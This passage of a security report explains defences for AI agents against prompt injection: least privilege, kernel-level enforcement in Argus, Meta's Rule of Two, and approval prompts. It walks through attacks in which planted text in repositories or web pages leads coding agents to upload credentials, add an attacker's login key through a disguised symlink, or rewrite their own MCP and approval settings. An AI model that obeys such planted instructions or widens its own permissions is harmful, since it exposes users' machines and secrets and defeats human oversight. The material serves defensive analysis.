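A field can still contain whatever the attacker wrote. If the main agent requests the landlord's account number and the notice contains the attacker's, the worker will return the attacker's number, which is a valid account number. AgentSys is therefore better at blocking commands than false facts, and an agent that makes payments would still need a list of approved accounts.

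### Fewer rights and fewer ways out

Least privilege can block an attack that nobody has detected. In the AgentDojo comparison, Progent's limits on tools and arguments cut the attack success rate from 30.66% to 7.17% with almost no loss of ordinary work. Some attacks still succeeded because an attacker can misuse whatever the task allows.

OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that reads an instruction in a repository to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. If the agent can propose changes but not merge them, and the repository's rules block the package, the agent may waste some time or write a bad proposal, but nothing reaches customers. The extra work falls mostly on administrators, who have to decide what access each task needs. OpenAI also advises pausing for a decision when a task needs more access than its limits allow, because an agent that widens its own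 access soon has the broad rights the limits were meant to prevent.

Limits on outgoing connections apply later in the path, after the agent has found something worth stealing. A short list of permitted destinations would block a direct request to the attacker's server. EchoLeak and SearchLeak got around such a list by using Microsoft services that passed the request on, so defenders also have to know what each permitted site will do with a request. Defenders can also let the agent open only addresses from trusted sources, not ones it has built itself. But a research agent that has to explore the open web can't work this way, so keeping private data away from it is more practical.

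### Enforcement in the operating system

An agent that runs commands has to ask the operating system to open a file, start a program or contact a server, however its instructions are worded. Argus, which Kashyap and colleagues built for Linux, checks those requests in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It uses what the user typed to work out which files and sites the task needs. It then holds any attempt to send data, change files outside the task's folder or delete existing files until it has established that the task allows that action.

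In one example, a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and a file in the project tells the agent to upload the user's AWS credentials. Argus allows the credentials to be read but marks the program that read them, and the mark spreads to every program that receives data from it. A marked program can send data freely only to destinations the user named. A language model must approve transfers to any other destination, even one on the general list of permitted sites. Argus stops the upload command but leaves the agent running, so the agent can still fix the test.

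The researchers tested four models on 126 attack scenarios. They ran each scenario five times and counted the attack as successful if it worked in any run.

| Model | Scenarios in which the attack succeeded, without Argus | With Argus | False alarms in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
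| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average. All attacks that tried to shut down Argus failed because Argus runs outside the agent's reach.

At least 73% of attack scenarios failed on every model when the attacker wanted to run a command or steal credentials. Only 20% to 47% failed on the three weaker models when the attack came through a web page, a file or search results, because fetching a page for an attacker looks much like fetching one for the user. Argus also doesn't protect against harm done entirely through permitted actions, such as writing false figures in a report the user asked the agent to edit. It would help a coding agent more than an email assistant that runs on its supplier's servers, where the customer can't install anything.

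On the new benchmark, using GPT-5.1, attacks failed in 61.1% of scenarios with Argus and 54.8% with CaMeL, although CaMeL had stopped every attack in the AgentDojo tests. Two differences may explain CaMeL's weaker result. The new benchmark gave agents a real command line, so a single permitted tool could do almost anything, and one of its nine groups of attacks put the hostile instruction in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts. In both comparisons, the researchers' own system gave the best balance of security and completed tasks, so independent tests would be valuable.

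Simpler limits of this kind are already available. The security company Sophos describes a tool called nono, which uses the kernel to block an agent's access to sensitive files from the moment it starts. OpenClaw's optional sandbox runs tool calls in separate containers, though its documentation warns that this "is not a perfect security boundary".

### The Rule of Two

These defences can be combined, but a developer also needs a way to decide whether a planned agent is too dangerous to run unattended. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

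- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world

If an agent needs to read untrusted input, access private data and communicate externally, a person should approve its actions, or they should pass some other reliable check. For an assistant that can read a user's mailbox and send mail, the developer could let it read messages only from trusted senders, give it a test mailbox with no private data, or let it write only to known recipients unless the user has checked the draft. Each option breaks the path from a hostile email to stolen mail at a different point.

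The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because its third property also covers agents that delete files or make payments. In a later addition, he objected to one combination that Meta's diagram marks as safe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems.

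Meta could reply that a system where changes do serious harm is sensitive by definition. The rule would then work, but only for developers who know which systems are sensitive. Cline's developers might reasonably have counted only two properties for their triage agent, because it had no publishing secrets and the danger came from the cache it shared with the release workflow.

The rule covers only a single session, which leaves another gap because a poisoned memory can carry untrusted text into a later session that seems to have only trusted input. Meta says the rule doesn't replace least privilege or prevent lesser harms, such as a false answer. It also says a design that follows the rule can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

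### When approval prompts fail

Meta treats human approval as the main safeguard for agents with all three properties. Earlier experiments found that people often accept unsafe requests, though less often when the approval prompt gives more information. Two disclosures from July 2026 showed that even a careful user can approve the wrong thing if the prompt is inaccurate or describes only part of what will happen.

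Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes an attack on six coding assistants. It uses symbolic links, an old feature that makes one file name lead to another file. The attacker publishes a project containing a link disguised as a settings file, which leads to the list of keys that allow login to the developer's computer. The project includes instructions to add a line to the settings file. The user approves a harmless-looking edit, and the assistant adds the attacker's key to the list. The attacker can then log in without a password.

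| What the user saw | Assistants |
|---|---|
| A prompt that named the harmless file, not the real target | Claude Code, Cursor, Google Antigravity |
| A choice that appeared only after the assistant had changed the file | Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf |
| No prompt | Augment |

Claude Code had correctly identified the real file in its reasoning, but the prompt didn't mention it. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had not announced a fix by the time Wiz published.

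Anthropic rejected the report because the user had chosen to trust the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replies that consent means little if the prompt names the wrong file. Wiz has the better argument, since a user who trusts a folder hasn't agreed to changes outside it. Anthropic also said it had added a warning about such links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, so the two accounts conflict.

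Nicole Fishbein of the security company Intezer and Eran Segal of Kodem Security made the second disclosure, about Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) explains that Kiro keeps a file listing its MCP servers and the commands that start them. Kiro could change this file without asking the user, and it ran the commands whenever the file changed.

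| Step | What the user saw | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a page | A request for permission, which the user granted | Kiro downloaded the page with hidden instructions in tiny white text |
| Read the page | A helpful summary | The model also read the hidden text |
| Write a file | A mention that Kiro had written one | Kiro added the attacker's command to its own settings |
| Reload the settings | Nothing, or a warning | The command ran, whatever the user answered |

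The prompt in this case was accurate, but it covered only the first step. A user who approves it has agreed to let the agent read a page, but not to let instructions on that page run a program. The attack succeeded within one or two attempts in the researchers' tests. However, in their published demonstration, the user told Kiro to fetch the page "and follow the instructions", which made the model's mistake more likely. Fishbein says that an ordinary request to summarise a page could also start the attack.

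An approval prompt must appear before the action and show the real file or destination to be useful. It should also describe the action's effect, because the name of a familiar tool doesn't tell the user much. Some actions are better blocked altogether. For example, an agent seldom needs to edit the file that sets which programs it may run, so the software can refuse those edits.

### Patching and containment

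Amazon fixed the Kiro flaw with an ordinary software update. Intezer reported the flaw in February 2026, and by 3 April Amazon had released a version that protected the file. Amazon didn't issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for it. A related entry, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), credits another company, Cymulate, with finding that Kiro could write to other files that run commands when the user opens a folder. Amazon fixed that flaw in version 0.11.

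Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes an earlier, similar attack. On the day Kiro was released in July 2025, Rehberger used planted text to make it change its MCP settings. Rehberger also made it approve every command in advance by editing a different settings file. Amazon reported both problems fixed within three weeks, but Intezer found a similar route about six months later.

A patch to a conventional program removes a specific mistake, and defenders can check that the old attack no longer works. Amazon's patches protected particular files in the same way, but the model could still follow hidden instructions, so the next unprotected file gave attackers another way to run code. A new model may follow such instructions less often, but no update can guarantee that it never will.

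Defenders therefore need to test containment differently. They can assume the model will follow the attacker's instructions, have it attempt the harmful action, and check whether something outside the model stops it. A block on all changes to startup and security settings would pass this test for each of the Kiro attacks. It would still need updates as developers add tools and settings, and patches for any flaws in its own code.

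To contain an agent after an attack, responders have to both stop it and revoke its access, which OpenAI points out are separate jobs. A stopped agent may already have passed a valid token to another service, and revoking a token doesn't halt work already under way. Responders then have to look for anything the agent changed, including its memory.

### Conventional controls that still work

Organisations already use many of the necessary controls. Software updates fix flaws in the programs around the model, such as the link filter in EchoLeak. Short-lived credentials and narrow roles limit what a thief can do with stolen keys, whether they came from a prompt or a stolen laptop. Network segmentation keeps a hijacked agent away from systems it doesn't need, and code review can catch a bad change whether a person or a model wrote it.

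Ordinary monitoring can also catch the later steps. Wiz says its product raises an alert when a downloaded project contains a link to a sensitive file, and another when any program changes the list of login keys. The second alert would work just as well against a conventional intruder.
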